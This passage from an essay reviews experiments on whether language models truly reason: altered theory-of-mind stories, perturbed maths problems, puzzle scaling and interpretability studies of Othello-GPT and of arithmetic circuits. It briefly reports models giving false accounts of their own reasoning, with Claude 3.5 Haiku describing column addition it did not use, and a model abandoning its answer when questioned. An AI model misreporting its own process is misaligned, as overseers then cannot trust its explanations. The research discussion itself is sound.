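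The critics' better argument is that five minutes of small talk with an ordinary participant is an easy test. Rapaport's distinction between credulous and incredulous judges leads to the definite prediction that experts with more time would identify the machine. If they did, the 2025 result would reflect the test conditions more than the model. If they could not, the critics would have to fall back on the claim that no conversation is enough, which Searle and Block defended long before.

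People can fail the test too. Interrogators chose GPT-4.5 with its persona over the real human 73% of the time, and nobody concluded that these human participants could not think. Turing had already said that a machine that failed the game might still be able to think, and the same evidently holds for people.

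## Experiments with altered tests

A critic who suspects that a machine passed a test by a shortcut can often check by altering the test. The alteration has to break the shortcut without affecting anything the real ability depends on. If a model has memorised the answers to a set of arithmetic problems, it should fail when the numbers change, whereas a model that can do arithmetic should do as well as before. The critic's suspicion is about mechanism, but it now leads to a prediction about behaviour that could turn out to be false. A retreat to mechanism that leads to such a test is principled, as long as the critic accepts the result.

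In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, the psychologist Ullman (2023) explains why one failure on an altered test can matter more than many passes on the original. Suppose a machine answers 100 questions like 5 × 5 and 3 × 7 correctly, then gets 213 × 261 completely wrong. It still scores 99%, but the failure suggests that it never learned a general way to multiply.

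Suppose a model with a general procedure would pass an altered question with probability 0.95, and a model with only a shortcut would pass with probability 0.2. A failure then divides the odds that the model has the general procedure by 16 (0.8 / 0.05), while a pass multiplies them by 4.75. More passes on the original questions hardly change the odds, because both kinds of model pass those. But the figure of 0.95 assumes that the alteration didn't make the question harder. If even people who have the ability pass only 70% of the time, and the same rate applies to a model with the general procedure, a failure divides the odds by less than three (0.8 / 0.3). An experimenter can't tell which case applies without giving the altered questions to people.

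### The bag of popcorn

"Theory of mind" is the ability to work out what other people know, believe and want. Psychologists often test it in children with stories about false beliefs. In one, Sally hides a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. A child who understands that Sally has a false belief will say she will look in the basket.

In February 2023 Michal Kosinski of Stanford gave stories of this kind to several language models and reported that GPT-3.5 did about as well as nine-year-old children. In one story, Sam finds a bag full of popcorn with a label that says "chocolate". She can't see inside, and she reads the label. Given a sentence to complete about what she believes, GPT-3.5 chose "chocolate" with a probability of 99%. Kosinski argued that either such models had a theory of mind or the tests did not measure one.

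Ullman replied the same month with eight altered stories. In one, he made the bag transparent so that Sam could see the popcorn, but GPT-3.5 still gave a 95% probability that she believed it contained chocolate. In another, Sam had filled the bag and written the label herself, and the model still favoured chocolate. The wording of the question sometimes mattered. In the transparent-bag story, the model leaned towards popcorn when Ullman asked what Sam loves eating. An earlier version of his paper had reported chocolate for this question too, and he traced the discrepancy to an extra space before one of the sentences. Because the space has nothing to do with what Sam believes, this sensitivity is further evidence against a robust understanding of her beliefs.

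Kosinski then made his test much stricter. The revised version, *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (Kosinski, 2023), describes 40 tasks. Each has a false-belief story, three closely matched stories in which the character's belief is true, and reversed versions of all four. Two of the matched stories resemble Ullman's alterations, with Sam looking inside the bag or a cousin telling her what it contains. A model had to answer all 16 prompts correctly to solve a task. The November 2022 model whose results had started the argument solved 20% of the tasks, while GPT-4 solved 75%, which Kosinski compares with six-year-olds' performance.

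Both sides handled this exchange well. The critic predicted specific failures and found them, and the enthusiast added similar controls and reported that scores fell. But the comparison with six-year-olds comes from earlier studies in which children took other versions of the tests, so nobody knows how many of these 40 tasks a six-year-old would solve. The scoring is also severe, since a child who lost concentration and missed one of a task's 16 questions would fail the whole task. If a model's mistakes were independent, it would need to answer about 90% of individual questions correctly to solve 20% of the tasks, and about 98% to solve 75%.

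The true-belief stories matter because a model could pass the ordinary test by assuming that the character is always wrong. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) reproduces results from another team's test that point to this problem. OpenAI's o1-preview answered 100% of the questions about false beliefs correctly but only 36% of those about true beliefs. The older GPT-4o answered 38.5% of the false-belief questions correctly and 80.5% of the true-belief ones.

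de Haan and colleagues also wrote 14 new stories based on seven of Ullman's alterations, since newer models might have trained on the stories he published. They scored both the answer and the explanation, on a scale from 0 to 1. The table compares GPT-3.5's original mistakes with the average scores of two reasoning models on the new stories.

| Alteration | Probability GPT-3.5 gave to the wrong belief, 2023 | Claude, with reasoning, on new stories | GPT-5 on new stories |
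|---|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | 95% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Sam cannot read the label | 98% | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| A trusted friend has told Sam what is inside | 97% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label | 87% | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| Someone moves a cat between transparent containers | 94% | 0 | 0.5 |
| The cat sits on the containers, not in them | 97% | 0 | 0 |
| The absent person hears that the cat will be moved | 97% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
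| The question is about the person who moved the cat | 99% | not tested | not tested |

Most of the failures that Ullman found had disappeared when models were tested on new stories they could not have memorised, but two kinds remained. In one story, Adu leaves a flower on a chest and goes to school, and Lin moves the flower onto a suitcase. Claude predicted that Adu would look for it on the chest when he came back. Its reasoning summary described this as "a classic false belief task", although Adu would see the flower as soon as he looked around.

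This looks like a shortcut, but de Haan and colleagues suggest that the altered test is harder than it seems, because a reader has to picture the room to notice that the flower is in plain view. One of Ullman's results is hard to explain this way, since GPT-3.5 still made the mistake with the transparent containers when the story stated that the person looked around carefully. Researchers could test the explanation on current models by first asking whether a person entering the room would see the flower. If a model answers yes and still predicts that Adu will go to the chest, a failure to picture the scene can't explain the mistake. Researchers should also give the test to people, since some may think that Adu would naturally glance at the chest first.

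*CoMMET* (2026), a benchmark that uses pictures as well as text, discusses later models, some as recent as Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. It reports nearly perfect performance on simple tasks but much weaker performance on harder ones, especially those that ask why a character did something. It concludes that the models do not yet have a consistent or robust theory of mind. Questions about why people act are harder for humans too, so a lower score on them is weaker evidence of a shortcut than a failure on the transparent-bag test.

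### New numbers and irrelevant kiwis

School mathematics problems are easier to alter than stories about beliefs because anyone can change the numbers and calculate the new answer. Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple did this in *GSM-Symbolic* (2024). They took 100 word problems from GSM8K, a widely used set of primary-school mathematics questions, and turned each into a template with blanks for names and numbers. They filled in each template 50 times and tested more than 20 models on the resulting problems.

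Most models scored lower on the new versions than on the originals, and changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names did. But the drop was often small, and GPT-4o still scored about 95%. If GPT-4o had only memorised the published answers, its score should have fallen sharply, so for the best models this part of the experiment is evidence against the simplest form of the critics' suspicion.

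Mirzadeh and colleagues also emphasised how much scores varied between the 50 versions. Some variation is unavoidable. A model with an 80% chance of answering each question correctly would typically score between 72 and 88 on 100 questions by luck alone. Desi Ivanova and colleagues argued in *Towards More Rigorous Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) that chance could explain many of the reported differences.

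In another version of the test, Mirzadeh and colleagues added a clause that sounded relevant but did not affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but some models subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185. Scores fell by up to 65 percentage points. The score of o1-preview fell least, by about 17 points. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that models imitate steps of reasoning from their training data instead of reasoning logically.

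The mistake suggests a shortcut, something like "use every number in the question", but children use it too. In a French study from around 1980, researchers told primary-school pupils how many sheep and goats were on a ship and asked how old the captain was. Most pupils combined the numbers and gave an age. Teachers concluded that the children had learned a bad habit from school exercises, in which every number usually matters, not that they were incapable of reasoning. Mirzadeh and colleagues did not give the kiwi problems to people, so they could not say how far the models fell short of a typical pupil.

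These scores are for models from 2024 and are now out of date. Later reasoning models generally get the kiwi problem right, but it has become so famous that their success is weak evidence that they can ignore irrelevant information. A better test would be an unpublished problem with a new irrelevant clause, preferably also given to schoolchildren at the same time.

### Right answers and the wrong rule

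Experimenters can also keep the subject the same and ask for a different kind of answer. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, by Marina Mancoridis and colleagues, tests whether models that can define a concept can also use it. Its 32 concepts come from literature, game theory and psychology, such as the haiku, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy. Seven models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. Mancoridis and colleagues then asked them to classify examples, write new ones and edit existing ones, and counted each model's mistakes on concepts it had defined correctly.

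The average failure rate was 0.40 for both writing and editing examples, and 0.55 for classifying them. The classification figure is twice the actual error rate, which was about 27%. Mancoridis and colleagues doubled it so that 1 would equal chance, since guessing would get half of the examples right.

Mancoridis and colleagues call this "potemkin" understanding, after the sham villages supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great. Their argument depends on the claim that a person who can define a concept clearly can nearly always use it. That is plausible for a haiku, but much less so for Newton's third law, which many physics students can recite and then apply wrongly, and perhaps also for the sunk cost fallacy. They judged from examples that people who understood the concepts would not make the models' mistakes, but did not measure how often people made them. They also tried a stricter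 entry test, which required correct classifications as well as a definition, and found only a modest improvement.

Mancoridis and colleagues also asked models to grade their own answers. One model correctly defined second cousins as people who share great-grandparents but not grandparents. It then generated a related question about two people whose parents' grandfathers were brothers, and correctly answered "third cousins". When asked to grade that answer, it wrongly marked it incorrect. Mancoridis and colleagues count such disagreements as evidence of misunderstanding, whether the mistake is in the answer or the grading. This is reasonable when a model is presented as understanding kinship, though many people would fail the same test.

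A related measure of incoherence varied widely between models. On a scale where 1 means no better than chance, GPT-4o scored 0.64 and o3-mini scored 0.03. The average of 0.22 is therefore a poor guide to any one model, and o3-mini's score shows that incoherence was not a fixed property of language models even then. These models are now old, so anyone who cites the study against a current model should rerun it and include human participants.

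In a 2025 study, *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?*, Claas Beger, Melanie Mitchell and colleagues examined the rules behind models' correct answers. They used ConceptARC, a collection of coloured-grid puzzles related to the ARC-AGI benchmark. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule behind the change and apply it to a new grid. The designers built every puzzle around a simple idea, such as inside and outside or top and bottom. The researchers asked models for the rule as well as the finished grid.

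When the models received the puzzles as text, some matched human accuracy, but their rules relied on surface features more often than people's rules did. The text represented each colour as a number, so a rule based on which number was larger might fit every example, although no person looking at the coloured squares would think of it. When the models received pictures, their accuracy fell sharply, yet they often stated the intended rule and then failed to apply it. Accuracy alone would therefore have overstated the models' grasp of the intended rules when they received text and understated it when they received pictures.

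That makes the method fair to both sides, but the rule a model states is only indirect evidence of how it reached its answer. De Haan and colleagues cite research showing that reasoning models do not always report the reasoning that led to their answer, and people are often wrong about their own reasons too. It would be more reliable to build a new grid on which the stated surface rule and the intended rule give different results. If the model's answer follows the surface rule, the model probably does use that rule. If the answer follows the intended rule, the explanation was misleading and the critic should give the model more credit.

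### Longer puzzles

Mirzadeh also wrote *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) with Parshin Shojaee and other Apple researchers. They gave reasoning models four kinds of puzzle whose difficulty they could increase step by step. In one of these, the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so seven disks need 127 moves and ten need 1,023.

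The models did well on puzzles of moderate size, but beyond a certain size their accuracy collapsed to zero. As the puzzles approached that size, the models began to write less reasoning before answering, although they had room for more. Giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi did not help much. Shojaee and colleagues took this as evidence of a fundamental limit to the models' reasoning.

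Alex Lawsen answered within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which listed an AI model as its first author. He argued that the models had run out of space because the experiment required them to write out every move. Shojaee and colleagues had also marked the models wrong for failing to solve some river-crossing puzzles that were impossible. In these puzzles, a boat has to carry pairs of people under rules about who may be left together, and no solution exists with six or more pairs and a boat for three. Lawsen reported that models could write a short program to solve a large Tower of Hanoi. He later said he had written the reply partly as a joke and that it contained mistakes.

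The complaint about impossible puzzles was correct and easy to verify. But it does not explain why models also failed at river crossings with only three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves.

The models' performance collapsed before they would have run out of space. Ten disks take 1,023 moves. At about ten tokens per move, that is roughly 10,000 tokens, or 20,000 if the model works out the whole list before copying it into its answer. The models could write about 64,000 tokens, enough to reach around 12 or 13 disks. A better defence of the models is that small errors accumulate. A model that gets each move right with probability 0.999 would complete all 1,023 moves without a mistake only 36% of the time. Most people would do worse without a physical puzzle, though Shojaee and colleagues did not test any people.

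In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues reran two of the puzzles. They let models solve the Tower of Hanoi in stages to keep each answer short, but the models still ran into trouble at around eight disks. For river crossings, they used only solvable puzzles and found that models could handle more than 100 pairs. The design of the original test therefore explained the failures on river crossings, but largely not those on the Tower of Hanoi. Both results apply to models from 2025, so they don't show where a current model would fail.

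Lawsen's point about programs also has a weakness, because solutions to the Tower of Hanoi appear in many textbooks and websites, and a model may reproduce one. An altered puzzle would help, such as one that starts with the disks scattered over all three pegs or forbids moves between two of the pegs. The textbook program would then give wrong answers, and a model that understood the puzzle would have to write a different one.

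### Matching behaviour or matching computation

Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) argue in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* that researchers disagree about whether models have a theory of mind partly because they ask different questions. People usually infer what someone believes or wants from how that person acts. Some researchers ask whether a model makes the same inferences as people (behaviour matching), and others ask whether it makes them by the same process (computation matching). They note that studies crediting models with a theory of mind mostly rely on behaviour matching, while studies denying it mostly rely on computation matching, so both may be right by their own definitions.

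Their example of the difference is a robot that passes the mirror test. In this test, researchers put a red mark on an animal's forehead and show it a mirror. If the animal touches its own forehead, they conclude that it recognises itself. An engineer could program a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it sees a red dot. The robot would behave like an animal that recognises itself, but that would be no reason to think that the robot recognises itself, or to doubt that the test works on children.

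Hu and colleagues favour computation matching, but it can be too strict a standard. A pocket calculator multiplies, though not the way people do. As Block's Martians illustrate, a process unlike the human one does not show that an ability is missing. To show that, a critic has to find that the process fails in cases where a system with the ability should succeed. Computation matching is also hard to apply, because psychologists disagree about how people infer what others believe. Some think we use something like a theory of how minds cause actions, others that we imagine ourselves in the other person's place, and others that we respond more directly to visible cues. Until they settle this, nobody can say for certain that a model's process matches ours.

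Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, use a standard that avoids both problems. They ask whether a model has a coherent and consistent account of how mental states cause behaviour, whether or not it resembles the human one. A Martian with a theory of mind should pass such a test. GPT-4o came close to human judgments on a simple task but failed a logically equivalent one. Its predictions about what people would do also fitted poorly with its inferences about what they were thinking. GPT-4o is an old model, but researchers can apply the same standard to any successor.

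Hu and colleagues also borrow a distinction between competence, which is the underlying ability, and performance, which is what someone manages to do with it under particular conditions. A tired mathematician who gets a sum wrong has not lost the ability to add. Developmental psychologists apply the distinction to children, some of whom fail an ordinary false-belief task but do better when the experimenter makes it less demanding.

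To answer the transparent bag question correctly, the reader also has to know what "transparent" means and connect it to what Sam sees. Wording can also mislead. In one story from another research team, a hard drive contains audio files, "yet, confusingly", its label says "video files". The reader may take "confusingly" as a hint that somebody is about to be confused, even though the engineer's boss then tells her to ignore the label.

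Ullman originally assumed that people would find such alterations trivial. Two years later, he and his co-authors reported that this was not quite right. Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024), in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, had given altered stories to people, who also did worse on them. The models still did significantly worse than the people, but their scores fell partly because the altered questions were harder. Hu and colleagues now recommend measuring human performance instead of assuming that it is perfect.

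### When a failure can be excused

When a model fails a test, its defenders often say that it has the ability but the prompt was bad or the test was unfair. Experimenters can sometimes check this, as with the excuse that models miscount the letters in "strawberry" because they process text as tokens.

Strachan and colleagues found that GPT-4 did well on most of their tests but badly at recognising a faux pas. In a typical story, a visitor insults some curtains without realising that her host has just bought them. Asked whether the visitor knew that the curtains were new, GPT-4 tended to answer that this was not stated in the story. A defender could claim that the model had understood but was too cautious to give a definite answer. The experimenters tested this by asking whether it was more likely that she knew or that she didn't, and GPT-4 then answered correctly.

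The experimenters were equally suspicious when LLaMA2, an open model, beat people on the same test. They changed the stories to vary how likely it was that the speaker knew, and found that the model probably just tended to say that people didn't know things, which happened to earn a high score because of the way the test was written.

Testing other excuses requires more careful controls. De Haan and colleagues asked a version of Claude, with its reasoning switched off, about a man called Jake who puts toys in a shoe box, labels it himself and then reads "nike shoes" on the label. Claude said Jake would believe the box contained shoes. When they asked why, it changed its answer and explained that Jake had put the toys there. They concluded that the model could solve the problem but did not do so reliably, and gave it half marks.

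They may be right, but "Why?" can sound like a hint that the answer was wrong, and Claude began its second answer with "You're right to question this!" The experimenters would need to ask "Why?" after correct answers too. If the model abandons those just as readily, its correction is not evidence of a hidden ability. De Haan and colleagues propose comparing models by whether they succeed at least once in several tries, which raises a similar problem. When a story offers only two possible answers, someone tossing a coin has a 97% chance of being right at least once in five tries. The measure works better for problems with many possible answers.

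Critics can dismiss a model's success, as Marcus did, by suggesting that its developers trained it on the published failures. Hu and colleagues call this "training away" and compare it to a multiplication table that gains an entry every time somebody finds a missing one. They recommend testing open models, which stay fixed once they are released, and doubt that new examples alone can solve the problem with models that companies keep updating. But new examples help more than Hu and colleagues allow, because a model cannot have memorised the answer to a question that nobody has ever shown it. Models may still have learned from the general pattern of Ullman's alterations, but when they pass fresh stories, the critic has to credit them with something broader than memorised answers.

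Ullman refused to publish a program for generating more alterations, because developers could use it to train a model to pass the tests without changing how the model works. He also wrote in 2023 that even if a future model passed all of his variations, someone could consistently accept the tests for children but deny that the model had a theory of mind. He cited Block's argument about process, and added that children learn from far less text and are probably built differently from models.

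He stated this before the models improved, so he did not invent it to explain away their later scores. He also believes that machines could have a theory of mind in principle, and thinks that existing computational models of how people reason about beliefs are a promising way to build one. But if passing every variation would not change a sceptic's mind, the sceptic needs to say what process is missing and how an investigator could recognise it inside a model, because otherwise the altered tests can only count against the machine.

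## Evidence from inside the models

Long before anyone built a large language model, some critics of neural networks said which process the networks lacked. Neural networks, which include language models, are made of simple connected units and learn by adjusting the strengths of the connections. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that such networks could not explain why human thought is systematic. For example, anyone who can understand "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John". Fodor and Pylyshyn thought this was because the mind combines reusable symbols according to rules, so a mind that can form one of these thoughts can also form the other. A network that only associates patterns might learn either sentence without the other.

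This led to a dilemma for supporters of neural networks. If a network doesn't combine symbols, it cannot explain systematic thought. If it does, it only implements a symbol system, as a silicon chip implements a program, and the symbols, not the network, explain systematic thought.

Fodor and Pylyshyn were writing about human psychology, where the dilemma is reasonable. Someone who wants to know how people think may well care whether networks offer an alternative to symbols or just a way of building them. But if critics use the dilemma to judge machines, no behaviour could count against the claim that intelligence requires symbols. They say that a network that fails at a systematic task lacks symbols, and that one that succeeds must have implemented them, so symbol processing deserves the credit.

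The claim that systematic behaviour requires symbols becomes testable once somebody says how to recognise a symbol inside a network without relying on the network's success. Researchers could then refute it by finding a network that behaves systematically without symbols. They could also find symbols in a language model, which would refute the claim that language models have none.

In *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), Gary Marcus argued that a mind has to apply operations to variables whatever their values, build complex representations out of simpler ones, and keep track of particular individuals as well as kinds. In one of his examples, a network learns to copy binary numbers but sees only even ones, which all end in 0. When people see the same examples and are then given 1111, they answer 1111. The network tends to answer 1110, because it has learned that the last digit is always 0 rather than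 that the output copies the input.

Marcus thought the brain was a network that operated on variables, and he disagreed with researchers who hoped to do without such operations. He could therefore be right that intelligence requires symbols while another critic is wrong that language models lack them. Evidence of symbols inside a successful model would support both conclusions.

### What Othello-GPT keeps track of

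Researchers can look for an internal process more easily when they know what a system ought to keep track of. Kenneth Li and colleagues used the board game Othello in *Emergent World Representations* (2023). Two players place black and white discs on an eight-by-eight grid. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A single move can change many squares, so a list of past moves doesn't directly show who holds which square.

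Li and colleagues trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from the game Othello, such as "E3, D3, C5". It was trained only to predict the next move, and it never saw a board or the rules. It almost always predicted legal moves. To check that it hadn't memorised the games, they chose one of the four possible opening moves and trained another version without any games that began with it, about a quarter of all possible games. This version still predicted legal moves in those games.

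Li and colleagues then tried to read the board from the model's internal activity, meaning the lists of numbers it passes from layer to layer. They used probes, which are separate, smaller programs that learn to predict a fact, such as whether square D4 is black, white or empty, from the internal activity alone. Linear probes, which can only add up the numbers with different weights, did badly, but more powerful probes got only 1.7% of the squares wrong. The same kind of probe got about a quarter of the squares wrong on an untrained network, so the probes weren't just working out the board by themselves.

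A successful probe shows that information is present in a model but not that the model uses it. Li and colleagues tested whether it does with a causal intervention, which means changing a model's internal state and checking whether its output changes as a hypothesis predicts. They altered Othello-GPT's internal activity so that it represented one disc as the opposite colour, and the model began predicting moves that were legal on the altered board. This worked even for positions that no legal game could reach, so they could not have appeared in its training data.

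Li compared the result to a crow that has listened to people calling out their moves in a board game and starts calling legal moves itself. Somebody looks at its perch and finds seeds laid out like the current board. When they rearrange the seeds, the crow calls a move that is legal only in the new arrangement.

Later in 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues found that linear probes worked after all if they were trained to detect "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white". The model predicts moves for both players in turn, so it makes sense that it represents the board from the point of view of whoever moves next. Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz, in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, treat this as evidence that the model organises its information in an intelligible way. A sceptic might have expected the information to be so disorganised that only a powerful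 probe could extract a board.

*OthelloGPT Learned a Bag of Heuristics*, a 2024 post by Adam Karvonen, Can Rager and others, examines how the model works out the board and reports that many of its units follow narrow local rules. One such rule might update a few squares in one row when someone has just played at A4 and the next square is occupied. The model seems to combine many of these rules instead of applying one general rule for flipping discs. Nanda and colleagues also found that it appeared to rely less on its representation of the board towards the end of a game, perhaps because cruder methods are good enough when few empty squares remain.

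Critics were wrong about Othello-GPT if they said that a system trained to predict the next token could learn only which moves tend to follow which. Enthusiasts were also wrong if they took the decoded board as proof that the model had worked out the rules as a person would. Those critics can still say that the model relies on "just heuristics", but these heuristics produce a representation of the board that the model uses, which the critics had said it could not learn.

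Othello is also a very small world. The board has 64 squares, each with three possible states, and the list of moves contains everything a player needs to know. Beckmann and Queloz accept that success here doesn't show that a language model can keep track of anything as open-ended as the real world.

### How networks add

Arithmetic suits the same kind of investigation because we know several ways to do it. In a 2023 experiment, Nanda and other colleagues trained a small network on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. On a twelve-hour clock, for example, 9 + 5 is 2. The network had to add on a 113-hour clock. It soon memorised the sums in its training set but did badly on all the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training set, its accuracy on the unseen sums rose to nearly 100%.

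The researchers examined the network and found that it had learned to treat numbers as rotations. On the twelve-hour clock, 9 is a turn of 270 degrees and 5 is a turn of 150. Together they make 420 degrees, which is one full turn plus 60, and 60 degrees is the position of 2. The network did the equivalent calculation using sines and cosines. The researchers disabled this circuit, the part of the network that carries out the calculation, to see how well the network did from memory alone. They then disabled everything else to see how well the circuit did by itself. The circuit had formed gradually before accuracy rose, and accuracy jumped as the network discarded what it had memorised.

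The experiment refutes the claim that networks can only memorise. However, this network only did modular addition, and its training included a penalty for large parameters, which favoured simple solutions. Without such a penalty, it didn't learn the general method.

Commercial language models learn arithmetic along with everything else, and their methods look messier. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues studied four open models and found that a small share of the units accounted for most of the models' arithmetic performance. Each of these units responded to a simple pattern in the numbers and made the answers that fitted it more likely. For 226 − 68, one unit might raise the probability of answers between 150 and 180, while another raises the probability of answers that end in 8. Together, enough units like these make 158 the most probable answer. When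 the researchers disabled the units for a particular pattern, the models got worse at the sums that matched it. They called the method a "bag of heuristics" and concluded that the models had neither memorised the answers nor learned a general algorithm.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, reports something similar in one of the company's own models, Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers replaced parts of the model with simplified substitutes that imitate the originals but are easier to interpret, traced how information flowed through them, and checked some of the results by intervening in the original model. To add 36 and 59, the model followed two paths at once. One estimated the size of the answer, and the other computed its last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Combining these gives 95. Some of the same parts were active when the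 model predicted the year of a journal article, which required adding the volume number to the year the journal began.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. This description of its process was false, but 95 was still the correct answer.

Whether this counts as "really" adding depends on how the critic defined adding beforehand. If it means using the column method taught in schools, these models didn't add. But many people doing mental arithmetic also estimate the total and then check the last digit, and we still call that adding. A critic has a better case if they can use the method to predict the model's mistakes. A model that combines narrow patterns may do well on short numbers and increasingly badly on longer ones, where no single pattern narrows the answer down very far. Experimenters can test this by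 comparing its errors with those of people using pencil and paper, or of a model that writes out its working.

### Variables inside a language model

The most direct evidence on Marcus's demand comes from a task he helped make famous. In 1999 he and his colleagues played made-up syllables to seven-month-old infants. Some infants heard ABA sequences like "ga ti ga" and "li na li", and others heard ABB sequences like "ga ti ti". The infants then listened longer to sequences of new syllables that broke their pattern. Because they had not heard these syllables during training, Marcus argued that they had learned a rule about variables.

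In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), Yukang Yang and colleagues tested open language models on the same kind of pattern. Each prompt contained a few examples made of randomly chosen tokens, followed by an incomplete one. After examples of the pattern ABA, for instance, the model should complete "wo fe" with "wo".

Yang and colleagues found a three-step process carried out by attention heads, which move information between positions in a text. Heads in the early layers represented each token by its role in the pattern, so that "ga" and "li" both became something like "A". Heads in the middle layers used the earlier examples to predict which role came next. Heads in later layers found the token with that role in the incomplete example and produced it. To test this account, they copied the activity of the relevant heads from one prompt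 into another. The models' predictions changed as expected if the copied activity represented a role rather than a particular word.

This is close to what Marcus meant by an operation on variables. Yet, as Keller and Eisenmann point out, nothing in the architecture or training of language models explicitly encourages them to manipulate symbols. The evidence contradicts the claim that language models cannot represent a variable. It also supports the claim that abstract reasoning requires symbols, and Yang and colleagues likewise conclude that such reasoning depends on symbolic mechanisms. The claim about symbols would have been at risk if the models had solved the task and nobody could find anything resembling a variable.

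The study covers only part of Marcus's list. Completing short patterns doesn't require a model to build phrases inside phrases or keep track of individuals. Fodor and Pylyshyn also wanted an explanation of why minds have to be systematic. A network that just happens to be systematic, because it acquired variables after suitable training, doesn't provide one. They asked for this explanation in 1988, so a critic who asks for it today isn't adding a new requirement. But the requirement applies to theories of the human mind, and a machine could be useful or even intelligent without meeting it.

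None of this evidence would persuade someone who accepts Searle's Chinese Room argument, in which a man manipulates symbols perfectly without understanding them. The dispute about symbols also continues outside the models, as in Marcus's response to the symbolic notes OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote in 2026.

### Good predictions from a bad map

Keyon Vafa and colleagues found in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) that a model can predict well without an accurate internal picture of what it is predicting, so the Othello result does not generalize to every system that predicts well. They trained models on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in New York City. The models almost never proposed an impossible turn and could usually find a valid route between two places, even though their internal picture of the city was inaccurate.

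Vafa and colleagues tested whether the models had learned the street map by looking for inconsistencies in their output. Suppose two taxis reach the same corner by different routes and have the same destination. Any directions that work for one from there will work for the other, so a model that has learned the map should treat the two journeys alike. These models often didn't. The map that Vafa and colleagues reconstructed from the models' predictions contained streets that do not exist, some running over others at physically impossible angles.

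The faulty map mattered when a model had to take a detour. Forcing one of the models off its chosen route at about 1% of turns cut its success rate from nearly 100% to about two-thirds. People also have distorted mental maps, but a driver who knows New York can get round a closed street. A model trained on random routes handled detours much better than those trained on efficient ones, probably because its training data covered more of the city.

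In a second study, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and others trained a model that accurately predicted the orbits of planets. They then gave it some further training to predict the force acting on each planet, which is easy to calculate with Newton's law of gravity. The formula that best described the model's answers made no physical sense, and it changed when they tested a different sample of solar systems, even though Newton's law is the same for all of them.

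The orbit model resembles the LOOK-UP program, which predicted falling objects better than Newton's formula but contained no formula. Critics can fairly cite both of Vafa's studies as evidence that good predictions don't guarantee a good internal model. But they can't generalise from these studies to every network, because an Othello model trained on random games did much better on the same 2024 tests. The quality of a network's internal model seems to depend on its training data, so the claim that "language models have world models", or that they have none, is too broad to test.

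### When every explanation fits

Looking inside a model may not settle these arguments, because a claim about mechanism can also be unfalsifiable if the method for finding the mechanism would find it in anything. Two studies from 2025 show how this can happen.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether only one explanation of what a network does can meet the usual standards of evidence. They trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three units each, to compute "exclusive or" (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. One way to compute it is to check that at least one input is true and that they are not both true. Another is to check whether the first is true without the second, or the second without the first. The network was small enough that the researchers could try every possible explanation of certain kinds.

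They first looked for parts of the network that could do the whole job on their own, and found 85. These had an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each in terms of logical steps, or 45,543 in total. They then worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for places where the network might be carrying them out. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for both algorithms. According to the usual causal tests, then, the network was computing XOR in two different ways and in many places.

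The problem got worse as networks grew, with the median number of explanations that started from a circuit rising from 38 to 910,000 over a range of sizes. Training one network on several logical tasks at once reduced the number, presumably because the network had less spare capacity, but didn't eliminate the problem. When Méloux and colleagues trained a bigger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 adequate circuits in its last few layers alone.

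Studies of addition may face the same difficulty. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark report that language models represent numbers on a helix and add them by something like the rotation method. They studied three models, and Nikankin and colleagues found a bag of heuristics in two of them. Both teams supported their accounts with interventions. The accounts may be compatible, since units that each respond to a pattern could together carry out a rotation. But a critic could cite the heuristics to show that these models have no algorithm for addition, and an enthusiast could cite the helix to show that they have an ingenious one.

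Having several explanations isn't always a problem. Physicists can describe the same motion with Lagrange's equations or Hamilton's, which posit different things but predict the same results. Méloux and colleagues note that one could require only that an explanation predict a network's behaviour and help people control it. That may be enough to settle a broad dispute, such as whether a model has memorised its answers or computes them, as long as all the explanations that fit the evidence agree on that point. It isn't enough to support a critic's claim that a model does the right thing by one particular wrong process if the evidence fits an acceptable process equally well.

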